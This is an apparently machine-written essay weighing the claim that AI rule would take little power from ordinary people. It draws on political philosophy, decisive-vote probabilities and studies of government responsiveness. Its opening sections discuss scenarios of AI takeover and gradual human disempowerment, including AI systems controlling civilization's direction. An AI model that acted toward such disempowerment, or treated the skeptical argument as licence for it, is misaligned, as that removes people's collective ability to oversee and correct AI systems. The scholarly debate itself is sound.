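# Whether ordinary people already lack control over humanity's future

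## The argument that AI rule would take little power from ordinary people

AI rule means that artificial intelligence (AI) systems make the decisions that determine society's course while people go on living in comfort. Researchers on AI risk treat it as one way the technology could go wrong without killing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way to regain it. The paper lists this outcome alongside human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilization. The skeptical reply is that ordinary people today have almost no influence over wars, markets or the direction of technology, so AI rule would take little real power from them.

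Many people still feel that they would lose something under AI rule, and part of their fear is practical. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) considers how humans might slowly lose influence, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. The government it describes looks efficient and even benevolent, and keeps its democratic institutions and oversight boards. But its decisions may be too complex for citizens to criticise, the boards may need more AI to review the AI's work, and the state may have less reason to serve people than before. Citizens would then depend on AI systems to keep them comfortable and have few ways to insist on it.

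The rest of the worry about AI rule would remain even if people's comfort were never threatened. Suppose an AI could predict an election with certainty. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that announcing the predicted winner would still not replace the election, because the result draws its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The paper is about who should choose research questions, and it concedes that human judgment can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. Still, the analogy captures well the intuition that voters would lose something even if the winner and the policies were the same. A skeptic will ask how much of it any one voter ever had.

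### Millidge's essay

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this argument at length in a November 2025 essay. He grants that if AIs slowly took over the economy and then decision-making, it would certainly be very bad from the viewpoint of a unified "humanity". But he argues that the median individual is already almost totally disempowered, and that the change might make little practical difference to them.

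Millidge makes most of his case by describing an ordinary life. The median worker does a job that somebody nearly identical would do if she left. She buys too little to move a price or matter to any company's accounts. She has no say in the booms and busts that help determine whether she can buy a home, raise a family or get healthcare. Her vote almost never changes a result, and if it did, the politician she helped elect would probably follow donors or the general beliefs of the political class over any campaign promise. A recommendation algorithm largely picks what she watches in the evening, and she follows fashions that she did not start and cannot change. Scientists and engineers develop new technology far away from her. She can decline to buy it or vote for someone who might regulate it, but Millidge has already argued that her purchases and her vote have little effect. Nobody asked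 her whether she wanted smartphones, or whether her employer should move her job abroad. She has at best a moderate influence even over her children's beliefs, and it fades over the generations.

He then asks why it should matter to her whether the scientists, bureaucrats, bankers and media engineers who shape her circumstances are humans or AIs, if they are remote from her anyway. He points out that people in her position are mostly reasonably happy, and find meaning in family, work and hobbies that leave no mark on world history. He adds that the powerful are not much better off outside their own field. For example, a technology billionaire may change which products exist but have little effect on culture or the world economy.

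Millidge cites no data for most of these observations, and some are weaker than others. Moderate influence over one's own children, for example, is far more than none, and it matters more to many parents than any election. His argument also assumes that people keep some share of what an AI economy produces, through capital they own or through redistribution, much as the descendants of aristocrats live well without their ancestors' power. He accepts that people might get nothing if a single dominant AI held all the resources and did not care about humans. He concludes only that we should not necessarily expect the median person to find the change that bad, and he draws no conclusion about whether it would wrong them.

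### From a small loss to a small wrong

Someone who wants the moral conclusion has to add premises. The stronger argument goes like this:

1. The measure of what AI rule takes from a person is the power which that person loses.
2. An ordinary person has almost no power over collective outcomes now.
3. So AI rule takes almost nothing from her.
4. So, if her comfort is secure, AI rule wrongs her little or not at all.

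The closest argument in academic philosophy is in Jason Brennan's *Political Liberty* (2012), which is not about AI. Brennan argues that the rights to vote and to run for office are worth little to most people who hold them. If one random person were stripped of these rights, he thinks, it would not be very bad for her. There are exceptions, such as the career politician whose whole idea of a good life depends on running for office, but most people are not like that.

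Brennan points out that a right can be worth little to each holder and still be valuable in the aggregate, which causes problems for the four steps. He notes that few of us are clever enough to do much with the freedom to pursue physics, yet we all benefit from a society in which everyone has it. His thought experiment removes only one person's rights, whereas AI rule would remove everybody's at once, so a conclusion about his case does not carry over to AI rule.

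Brennan also separates how valuable a liberty is from how unjust it would be to take it away. A thief who steals junk from someone's basement disrespects the owner, even if the thief knows that the owner does not want it. Brennan takes no position on which political rights people are entitled to. But inferring that AI rule wrongs a person little because it takes almost nothing from her requires a link between value and entitlement that he declines to assume. A defender of the inference could say, for instance, that people are entitled to political power only so far as it does them some good, but that is a substantive view about justice and needs its own defence.

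Brennan also distinguishes whether people value their political liberties, which surveys can measure, from whether those liberties are worth valuing, which is a philosophical question. The distinction applies to Millidge's argument because the median person might not mind AI rule even if it took something valuable from her, or might mind it a great deal and be mistaken.

### What "power" means in the argument

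"Power" in the second step could mean several things. A person has *influence* over a decision if she contributes anything to it, even if her contribution doesn't change the result. Her vote or act is *decisive* if the outcome would have been different without it. She has *control* if she can set the direction of an outcome and correct it afterwards. A voter who breaks a tie casts a decisive vote, but she does not control what the winner does next.

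Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more technically as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because she could not have relied on winning. They also stress that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. One person may have no control over something that her city or country does control.

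*Collective power* is what a group can bring about by acting together, even if no member is decisive. In a summary of his book *Against Democracy*, Brennan (2016) writes, "How we vote matters, but how any one of us votes does not." He says that if everyone else in the country decided to dominate you through politics, your right to vote would protect you about as well as a bucket protects against a flood. The comparison is fair about a single vote, but the flood in it consists of other people's votes, which together have a great deal of power.

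Finally, *leverage* is power that comes from being able to withhold something others need, such as labour, taxes or obedience. One nurse who threatens to resign has a little leverage, but all the nurses in a hospital have a lot if they threaten to resign together.

The claim that an ordinary person has almost no power is most plausible if it means that she hardly ever decides an outcome and controls nothing large. It is more debatable if it means that she has almost no influence, because that depends on whether a tiny share in a very large decision counts as almost nothing. A list of what she cannot do alone also leaves out collective power and leverage, which she can hold with others.

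### One among billions, elites, or nobody

The argument is also ambiguous about why ordinary people have so little power. Millidge moves freely among three explanations. His examples of purchases and single votes suggest that each person has little influence because they are one among a vast number. His examples of donors and bankers suggest that elites decide, while those of booms, fashions and "global economic forces" suggest that nobody is in control.

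People can lack influence because too many others share the decision or because someone else makes it, and either can happen without the other. In a referendum where ten million people vote, the officials count honestly and the government carries out the result, hardly any voter could expect to be decisive, but the electorate still makes the decision, not an elite. In a workshop where the owner settles everything, ten employees have no more say than ten million would. Millidge's voter who tips an election and then watches the politician break every promise is in the same position as those employees, because the size of the electorate is no longer the obstacle.

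In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward A. Lee (2021) uses an example from the French philosopher Alain to show how technology can develop with nobody steering it. The fishermen of Brittany copied their boats from other boats. A badly made one sank after a voyage or two, so nobody copied it, and in that sense the sea designed the boats. This could happen even in a harbour with only a few boatbuilders and no elite among them. Lee thinks that technology in general develops this way, with engineers as little more than a source of mutations, so he concludes that we are not losing control because we never had it. He does not recommend giving up, however, because he says that incentives, penalties and public education can nudge the process, and that even gentle nudges can change its direction.

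The choice of explanation matters because AI rule would take something different in each case. If each person has little power only because there are so many people, then the ten million voters had power collectively, and AI rule would take all of it. If elites decide society's course, they are the most obvious losers, and what everyone else loses depends on how far they could replace, pressure or disobey those elites. If nobody controls society's course, AI rule would take no control away from anyone. But AI systems that did determine that course would have a power no human ever had, so the lack of human control is a poor reason for reassurance.

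A skeptic also cannot simply assert all three. If an elite decides an outcome, somebody is steering it, and it is hard to defend the claim that nobody steers any outcome. Lee calls it patently absurd to imagine billions of people collectively controlling anything. Chin and colleagues agree that humanity has no defined seat of authority, but they cite the ozone layer as something it managed to control anyway. People detected that industrial chemicals called CFCs were thinning the layer, agreed to ban them and carried out the ban, and the layer has been slowly recovering. This example shows that whether anyone steers can vary from one outcome to the next, though it does not settle whether anyone directs the long-run course of history, a question on which Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, has his own argument.

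### Losing power and losing welfare

The skeptical reply assumes that people live well, and it is easy to infer too much from that assumption. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales draws a useful distinction between three forms of disempowerment. Domination is being subject to another's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

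Bales describes a case in which humans are disenfranchised, meaning they lack control over the world, but not incapacitated, because they keep control over their own lives. Humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization across it. The AIs might leave Earth to humans because they had some minimal concern for people, or because humans had weapons destructive enough to make an attack too risky. People's daily lives could be excellent, but they would have no say in the overall direction of civilization. Bales leaves open whether that would be bad. He adds that if the AI systems had moral status and outnumbered us, the arrangement might be just once they existed, but it would not follow that we should create them.

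Bales also distinguishes power from welfare when he discusses domination. An AI that ruled people for its own purposes might leave them better off than before. He thinks this would still be domination, and that one would have to weigh its harm against the benefits. If he is right, secure comfort can compensate for a loss of power, perhaps fully, but it is not evidence that the loss was small.

Comfort does not guarantee control over one's own life either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, treats a person as disempowered when her beliefs about the world become inaccurate, her value judgments stop being authentically hers, or her actions no longer fit her values. On that view, an AI that substitutes its judgments for the user's risks disempowering her even if it is benevolent. So the skeptical reply has to assume that people in its comfortable future still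 make up their own minds about how to live. Otherwise they would lose a kind of power that ordinary people have now, and Millidge's points about elections and markets would not show that the loss was small.

Bales's notion of disenfranchisement applies to humanity as a species. He would count humans as still having influence if a single human dictator ran the world on a whim, although nearly everyone alive would have no say in anything. An ordinary person can therefore be powerless while humanity is not, which is roughly what Millidge believes about the present. So her powerlessness does not show that she has nothing to lose when humanity loses its influence. To show that, the skeptic needs the first of the four steps, that only the power she personally holds can count as her loss.

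## How much power one person among millions has

A citizen's share of power shrinks as her country grows, as Rousseau observed in *The Social Contract* (1762). He imagined a state of ten thousand citizens who hold all political authority together. Each has a ten-thousandth of that authority but must obey all of the laws. If the population rises to a hundred thousand, each citizen must still obey all of the laws, but her vote has a tenth of its former influence in drawing them up. Rousseau concluded that liberty decreases as the state grows.

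Constant made a similar observation in *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, an 1819 lecture in Paris. Citizens of the ancient republics continually took part in public decisions, and in return they let the community pry into their private lives. A modern individual is lost in the multitude and rarely notices any influence he has, so he cares more about enjoying his private life in peace. Millidge's median worker is much like this modern individual. But Constant still thought people needed political liberty. He warned that rulers would gladly relieve citizens of it and promise to take care of their happiness, and he urged his audience to refuse.

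### The chance of casting the deciding vote

More recent writers usually ask how likely one vote is to be decisive. Suppose a million people have voted for either candidate A or candidate B, and one more person has yet to vote. Her vote breaks a tie if the others have split exactly 500,000 to 500,000. The chance of that depends heavily on what one assumes about the other voters.

The simplest assumption is that each of the million voters decides by tossing a fair coin. The chance of an exact tie among n voters is then about √(2/(πn)), or 1 in 1,250 for a million. Political scientists use this chance, called the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, to measure voting power. Ingham and Kolodny (2023) explain in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* that it covers only the power the voting rule gives a voter, and by design excludes how people are likely to vote. It can therefore show whether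 a rule treats voters equally, but it can't forecast how likely a tie is in a real election.

Now suppose each voter still decides independently but favours A with probability 0.51. This multiplies the chance of a tie by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49)^(n/2) = 0.9996^(500,000), or about 10^-87, so the chance falls to about 1 in 10^90.

A forecaster would more naturally start from her own uncertainty about the result. Suppose her forecast for A's share of the vote is a bell curve centered on 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The height of the curve at 50% is 1/(0.03 × √(2π)), or about 13.3. Dividing that by a million gives a chance of about 1 in 75,000.

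| Assumption about the million other voters | Standard deviation of A's total | Chance of an exact tie |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | 500 votes | 1 in 1,250 |
| Each independently favours A with probability 0.51 | 500 votes | 1 in 10^90 |
| A's share is uncertain, centred on 50% | 30,000 votes | 1 in 75,000 |
| A's share is uncertain, centred on 51% | 30,000 votes | 1 in 79,500 |

The answers differ so much because independent choices almost cancel out in a large group. If a million voters each toss a coin, A's total will nearly always land within about a thousand votes of the expected number. With fair coins, the expected result is a tie, so an exact tie is relatively likely. If each coin has a 51% chance of favouring A, the expected total is 510,000 votes, and a tie is 20 standard deviations away. Real voters hear the same news and live through the same recessions, so they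 tend to shift together and a forecaster's errors do not cancel out. Once she allows for this, the range of likely results is 60 times wider, and expecting 51% rather than 50% hardly changes the chance of a tie.

The tiny figure comes from being far too sure who will win. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), Brennan used the same method for an election with as many voters as the US presidential race of 2004 and a candidate whom each voter favours with probability 0.505. He put the chance of a decisive vote at around 1 in 10^2,659. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, Barnett (2020) calculated that, on the same assumptions, the candidate with 49.5% support would have less than one chance in 10^2,652 of winning or even tying. No sensible forecaster would be that sure that a candidate trailing by a single point would lose.

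*Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) adds that past elections already count against Brennan's method. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had almost 2.5 million voters, depended on a single district where one more vote would have decided the result.

### Estimates for real elections

Ord's argument gives a minimum for the chance of a tie using only the number of voters n, the underdog's chance of winning p, and the assumption that the forecast has a single peak. The peak cannot be on both sides of a tie, so on at least one side, results become no less likely as they get closer to a tie. There are about n/2 results on that side, with a combined probability of at least p. A tie is at least as likely as any of them, so its chance is at least 2p/n. With a million voters and an underdog who has a 10% chance of winning, this is 1 in 5 million.

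Barnett gets a higher minimum by also assuming that favourites who fail to win come within ten points at least half the time. They did so in 11 of 12 upsets in US Senate races from 2010 to 2018. With the same million voters and the same underdog, the chance that one vote decides the election is then at least 1 in a million.

In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state polls a week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it. A vote decides such an election only if the voter's state ties and the winner needs that state to win nationally, so they multiplied the chances of those two things. They estimated a 1 in 60 million chance for the average American voter and about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

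In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Neyman (2024) estimated that a vote in Pennsylvania had a 1 in 3 million chance of deciding the election, and a typical swing-state vote a 1 in 6 million chance. A week before the election, he put the chance for a Pennsylvania vote at about 1 in a million, because the race still looked close. One of his readers independently reached 1 in 874,000 by multiplying a 1 in 306,000 chance of a tie in Pennsylvania by a 35% chance that the state would then decide the election. Donald Trump won the state by more than 100,000 votes.

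The chance is far smaller where one side is almost sure to win. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the 2008 estimates, discussed California in the comments on his post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), which is about Ord's argument. Between 15 and 20 million Californians vote in a presidential election, but the chance of a tie there is much less than 1 in 20 million. Ord's formula allows for this, because the underdog in California has almost no chance of winning.

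Ord argues that one vote can affect the outcome of a large election even though a very close result would go to a recount. Across a range of close results, an extra vote slightly raises the chance that a candidate gets a recount, avoids one or wins one. Together, these small effects give the vote about the same chance of changing the outcome as it would have without recounts.

A more serious worry is that all the estimates assume an honest count. A reader of Gelman's post imagined an intelligence officer who discovers the day before an election that a foreign state has compromised the voting machines. The officer would put his own chance of casting a decisive vote at zero because somebody else was choosing the winner, not because he shared the choice with millions of others.

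So the skeptic is right that hardly anyone will ever decide a national election. Someone who votes in fifteen presidential elections at odds of 1 in 60 million has about a 1 in 4 million chance of deciding any of them. But one of Neyman's readers suggested that parties look at the margin of victory when they choose their next candidates and policies. If so, a vote may still have a very small influence even when it doesn't decide the election.

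### A small chance of a large benefit

A vote that is very unlikely to decide an election could still be worth a lot, because it would affect so many people if it did. Barnett sets this out for a voter who wants whatever is best for the public. Let b be the average benefit per citizen of electing the better candidate, N the number of citizens and d the chance that her vote is decisive. The total benefit is b × N, and her vote is worth d × b × N / 2. The benefit is halved because a tied election would go to a coin toss without her vote, and the better candidate would win that half the time.

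As the population grows, the chance of being decisive shrinks but the total benefit grows. If d is at least 1/N, the larger benefit makes up for the smaller chance, and a vote is worth at least b/2 however large the country is. In the election with a million voters, suppose the better candidate is worth $100 to each citizen, or $100 million in total. At odds of 1 in 75,000, a single vote is worth half of $100 million divided by 75,000, or about $670. In Brennan's example, the candidate was worth $33 billion to the public. He valued a vote for her at a tiny fraction of a penny, but with a chance of 1/N it is worth about $135.

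Barnett uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer people who feel that it is irrational to act on chances this small. In the case, each of a nuclear reactor's many components has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. If there are many reactors and the engineers ignore all such chances, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. The case shows the danger of a general rule of ignoring tiny chances, though Barnett does not think it settles the question.

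The calculation also depends on the voter choosing well, and Barnett assumes that she is well informed. An ignorant voter has the same small chance of doing a great deal of harm. This matters more for whether she should vote than for how much power she has, because she has the same power whether she uses it well or badly.

A skeptic's stronger reply is that nearly all of the $670 goes to other people. The voter's own expected gain is less than a tenth of a cent. Barnett agrees that a purely selfish person would hardly ever have reason to vote. Gelman likewise defends voting in close, high-stakes elections as rational for people who care about others. If only her own interests count, a person who loses her vote still loses almost nothing.

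### A million shareholders without votes

People can lose a great deal when they all lose their votes, even if each vote has almost no effect by itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discussed the mistake of considering only the effects of each act by itself. Suppose that two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither of them made him worse off, because the other would have killed him anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In another of his cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases their victims' pain by too little for anyone to notice, and the victims end up in agony.

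Suppose a million clerks each strike one name off the electoral roll. Each clerk could say she had barely changed anything, but together they would have abolished elections. We have to judge AI rule the same way, by how much power it takes from everyone together.

Parfit's point is about which acts are wrong, but the skeptic is asking how much each person loses. That question is easier to answer for a company. Imagine one with a million shareholders, each with one share and one vote, that cancels all the votes but keeps paying the same dividends. Suppose that votes on who should run the company were as open as the election above, and that a good board was worth $100 to each shareholder. By the same arithmetic, each shareholder has lost a vote worth less than a tenth of a cent to her, and the million losses add up to about $670.

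But the shareholders could previously dismiss the board together, and now nobody can. If the board later keeps $100 million of the profits for itself, each shareholder loses $100, which is about 150,000 times what her own vote was worth to her. The sum of $670 was misleading because it added up what each shareholder would lose if only her vote disappeared. When all the votes disappear, she also loses the protection that other people's votes gave her. An investor who wanted to take over the company would pay almost nothing extra for one vote, but a great deal for a majority of 500,001.

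The skeptic can answer that the harm in this story comes from the board taking the money. If the dividends are guaranteed, nobody ends up poorer. Many investors choose to hold bonds or non-voting shares, and they don't feel oppressed. Likewise, an AI government that reliably kept everyone comfortable would have removed the harm that people needed their votes to prevent.

This is a good answer on income, if the guarantee is secure. Bondholders can be relaxed about having no vote because they can sue a company that stops paying. Under AI rule, it is unclear who outside the AI systems could enforce the guarantee.

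Even a perfect guarantee covers only what people thought to include. If the shareholders later decide that the company should stop mining coal, they will still receive their dividends, but the mining will continue. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) uses a similar case to separate having power from merely benefiting. A water system that needs no maintenance in his lifetime will always give him the clean water he wants, but it would still supply water if he came to prefer kombucha, so he has no power over what it provides.

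Abizadeh's view is more favourable to AI rule if the systems respond when people's wishes change. He argues that people can have power without doing anything, as long as they reliably get what they want because they want it. One of his examples is an old, bedridden mafia boss who can no longer punish anybody. His men still anticipate and carry out his wishes because they cannot imagine living any other way. On this account, humans with obedient AI servants might keep a good deal of power, even if they never voted or gave an order. But their power would be fragile, like the boss's, because he could do nothing if his men changed their habits.

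### Having power without being decisive

The shareholders had power as a group, but a skeptic can still deny that any one of them had much. She may be assuming that a person has power over an outcome only if it would have been different without that person. Abizadeh says this assumption is widespread. The influential political scientist Robert Dahl, for example, wrote that one agent exercises power over another by getting him to do what he "would not otherwise do".

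Abizadeh thinks this is a mistake and gives the following case. Three assassins want to push a car over a cliff with their victim tied up in the boot. None is strong enough to do it alone, but any two could. All three push, and the victim dies. No assassin was decisive, because the other two would have managed without him, but it would be strange to conclude that none of them helped cause the death.

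Abizadeh explains each assassin's role with a test from tort law. An act helps to cause an outcome if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that actually occurred and was enough to produce the outcome. Any two of the three assassins' pushes were enough to move the car, but a single push was not. The first man's push was therefore a necessary part of two of the three sufficient pairs, and Abizadeh calls it a partial cause. The assassin has no power to kill the victim alone, but he has some power to do it *with* the others.

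Power in this sense is essentially the capacity to get what one might want, so causing something is not enough. A man who takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar may cause a thief to rob him, but he has not exercised power over the thief. The person must also favour the outcome, and if she brings it about by acting, her action must be connected in the right way to her favouring it.

A vote can pass the same test as the assassin's push. If A wins by 600,000 votes to 400,000, no single vote for A was decisive. But any 500,001 of those votes would have been enough to win, and each vote for A belongs to many groups of that size that would have fallen short without it. So everyone who voted for A because they wanted A to win helped to bring about the result, while those who voted for B did not.

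Abizadeh has also proposed a way to score a vote's contribution. As Ingham and Kolodny apply it to five voters, a vote on the winning side scores 1 if there are three winning votes, 3/4 if there are four and 3/5 if there are five. A vote on the losing side scores 0. In general, a winning vote's score is the smallest possible majority divided by the number of winning votes, so each vote for A in the example scores about 0.83.

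A skeptic has reason to be suspicious of so high a score. By this measure, someone who votes with a 60% majority contributes about as much in a country of a hundred million as in a town of a thousand, although Rousseau was surely right that something has shrunk. The score measures how far the winning side could have done without her vote, not how far she could have changed the result, which almost no voter could have done at all. Abizadeh makes a good case that a voter who is not decisive can have influence, but he does not show that she has control in the sense the skeptical argument uses.

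Abizadeh accepts that people whose individual actions are not decisive may be unable to prevent a wrong, because they would need others to act with them, and that this may partly excuse them. If being one of many reduces a person's responsibility for an outcome, it plausibly limits her power over that outcome too.

### A majority, a prayer and a threatened workforce

In earlier work from 2021, Abizadeh went further and argued that people have more power when many others are disposed to act in concert with them, even if they have no power over those others. On this view, a member of a permanent majority is more powerful than a member of a permanent minority. Ingham and Kolodny test the claim by imagining a jurisdiction with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters. It regularly holds a plebiscite on white supremacy, which all the white voters always support and all the black voters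 always oppose.

The black voters plainly have a complaint. Abizadeh would explain it by saying that each of them has less power than each white voter, but Ingham and Kolodny find no such difference. Everyone has the same power on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, because it doesn't take into account how people are likely to vote. If one takes their actual votes into account, everyone's chance of being decisive is zero.

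Abizadeh's scores for partial contributions do not distinguish black voters from white voters either. A white voter who votes for white supremacy is on the winning side and scores about 0.75. A black voter who voted for it would score practically the same. A voter of either race who votes against it scores zero, because the rest of the majority still wins. The black voter could score only by supporting her own subordination, but the scores are based on how effective each person's two possible votes would be, and hers would be as effective as a white voter's.

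A difference appears only if we assume that if one white voter had opposed white supremacy, the other white voters would have too. The argument for this assumption is that something in society causes white people to vote alike, so if this man had voted differently, that cause must have been different. Philosophers call this a *backtracking* counterfactual because it changes the past to explain the different choice. Ingham and Kolodny think this is the wrong way to measure power. They also doubt that the other white voters would have voted differently even if backtracking were allowed. This man might have voted differently only because a colleague had changed his mind about racial justice, in which case the others would have voted as before.

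They illustrate the problem with a man named Jones, who prays for rain on exactly those mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. It usually rains when he prays and rarely when he does not. Jones has no power over the weather, but if we reason backwards from his prayer to the forecast, we can say that it probably would not have rained if he had not prayed. To find out what power he has on a given morning, we have to keep the forecast fixed and ask what his prayer would change.

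In their next example, which is closer to politics, a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union if the vote fails, so nobody votes for it. If one worker had voted for the union, it might have been because the boss had never made the threat, in which case everyone else would have voted for it too. It would still be a cruel joke for the boss to tell her that she has the power to bring in a union together with the others. Ingham and Kolodny deny that the individual worker has this power, but they don't deny that the workers have it as a group.

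They also show that one voter can be in the majority more often than another and still have less power. Suppose there are five voters. The first belongs to a minority and usually loses by four votes to one. Sometimes the second and third voters side with her, and then her vote is decisive in a three-to-two result. The fourth and fifth voters always oppose her, and their votes are never decisive. If her allies join her less than half the time, the fifth voter is on the winning side more often than she is. But as long as they join her more than about 13% of the time, her yes vote has a higher expected score than his yes vote on Abizadeh's own measure, and the same is true of their no votes.

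I find no easy way for Abizadeh to rescue his claim about majorities from these examples.

But they do not challenge his account of the three assassins, because it does not involve changing the past. Each assassin's push contributed to the death, given what the others actually did. So voters who are not decisive can have some power with others, but nobody gains extra power merely because many people happen to agree with her.

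The plebiscite supports the skeptic's factual premise, since no voter of either race can change the result alone. It gives less support to her moral premise, that a person's loss is measured by the power she personally holds. Each black voter has as much individual power as any white voter, yet the black voters have a serious complaint, so something else must explain it. Ingham and Kolodny suggest three possibilities: the black voters never get what they want, the policies oppress them, or black people as a group have less power than white people. The skeptic could accept either of the first two and reply that a comfortable life under AI rule would involve no such frustration or oppression. She could not accept the third so easily, because AI rule would leave every group of humans without power.

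If the threatened workers all voted for the union, it would win and they would all keep their jobs. But each of them votes against it because she cannot count on the rest. A secret ballot would make the boss's threat much harder to carry out, without giving any worker more votes or a better chance of casting the deciding one. The power a million people have together therefore depends a great deal on whether their institutions let them act together safely.

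## Whether the public moves governments

A secret ballot lets people act together safely, but that is of little use if the winners ignore them. If elites decide policy regardless of what the electorate wants, ten million voters have little collective power to lose to AI rule. Political scientists test whether elites do so by measuring *responsiveness*, the degree to which government policy follows public opinion. The best-known American result supports the skeptic's view that ordinary people already have little control.

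In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page studied 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that each asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. They estimated support among people with median incomes, to represent average citizens, and among affluent people at the 90th income percentile, as a proxy for the economic elite. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

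| Whose position | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient with the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A larger coefficient means the chance of adoption rises more steeply with support. Taken alone, the opinions of average citizens predict policy fairly well. But when the affluent and interest groups are evenly divided, a proposed change has about a 30% chance of adoption whether a small minority or a large majority of average citizens want it. When average citizens and interest groups are evenly divided, the chance rises from 18% if a fifth of the affluent are in favour to 45% if four-fifths are.

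Gilens and Page conclude that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". The coefficient near zero behind this conclusion means that once we know what the affluent and the interest groups want, knowing what average citizens want hardly helps to predict the outcome. Average citizens may still get the policy they want, but on this reading they get it because richer people want it too. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two income groups took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 89.6%. On those proposals, a government that obeyed either group would do what the majority of both wanted.

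The affluent are also far from controlling policy. The three sets of preferences together account for only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. When the affluent and the interest groups both strongly supported a change, the government adopted it only 56% of the time.

### Who wins when they disagree

Most middle-income people and most affluent people took opposite sides on 185 proposals. If a group wins when a change it favours goes through or a change it opposes fails, the affluent won 98 times (53%) and the middle-income group 87 times (47%). Bashir (2015) had reported the same 47% in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*. That figure contradicts the popular summary of Gilens and Page's work, that the elite almost always wins.

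But the count makes the two groups look more equal than they were. Most proposals fail whoever supports them, and the middle opposed 107 of the 185 proposals and favoured 78. The government adopted 60 of the 185, or 32%. If it had adopted 32% of the proposals each group favoured, the middle would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87. Instead, the affluent won 98 times and the middle 87. The affluent got 37% of the changes that they alone wanted, while the middle got 26%. The affluent's advantage amounts to only about eleven outcomes in 22 years.

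The poor, at the 10th percentile of income, do worse. Branham and colleagues give the adoption rate for every combination of support:

| Income groups with a majority in favour | Proposals | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 23.8% |
| Poor only | 70 | 18.6% |
| Middle only | 24 | 37.5% |
| Affluent only | 91 | 38.5% |
| Poor and middle | 54 | 20.4% |
| Poor and affluent | 16 | 31.2% |
| Middle and affluent | 97 | 34.0% |
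| All three | 881 | 40.0% |

The row for changes that the poor and the middle wanted but the affluent did not is the hardest to reconcile with a favorable view of American democracy. The government adopted these changes about as rarely as changes that none of the three groups wanted. However, there are only 54 such proposals, and the government adopted a much larger share of the 24 that the middle alone supported, which is hard to explain if the affluent can simply veto what they oppose.

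The affluent sometimes use their advantage to win liberal policies, as well as conservative ones such as lower taxes. Of the changes with a clear political direction that they won over the objections of middle-income people, 15 were conservative and 8 were liberal, including access to the abortion pill RU-486.

### Whether the data can tell the groups apart

The opinions of middle-income and affluent people are so similar that their effects on policy are hard to separate. Across all the proposals, the correlation between the two groups' opinions is 0.94. Gilens and Page reduce it to 0.78 by correcting for survey errors that the two groups share.

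Bashir argued that even 0.78 is too high for a reliable estimate. In his simulations, the true coefficient for average citizens was about 0.4, but Gilens and Page's method put it near zero more than 20% of the time. The simulations are weak evidence, though, because he kept only about 5% of his artificial datasets, and his selection favoured those in which average citizens seemed to matter little. Without that selection, and without reducing the simulated outcomes to yes or no, the method makes the same mistake less than 1% of the time.

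Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, has a more serious objection. In earlier work, Gilens had tried to separate the groups by studying only proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, Enns (2026) shows that this can hide the influence of the poorer group. The following invented figures show how, if half of the proposals with 50% support among the poor are in each of the middle columns:

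| Support among the poor | Adopted, if the affluent like it more | Adopted, if the poor like it more | Adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | no such proposals | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | no such proposals | 35% | 35% |

Within each kind of proposal, the adoption rate rises with support among the poor. Across all proposals combined, the rate is flat, because the proposals the poor like most are mainly of the kind that governments adopt less often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. When Enns allowed for it in the real data, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the coefficient for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

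Enns's correction does not show that the poor and the affluent have equal influence. Governments may adopt the policies that the affluent like more *because* the affluent like them more, in which case the correction removes some of the influence he wanted to measure. Gelman, whose estimates of the chance of a decisive vote appeared earlier, pressed him on this in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026). Enns replied that the pattern is an odd sort of advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. A better chance of passing would probably not have pleased the 83% of affluent people who did not support the cut.

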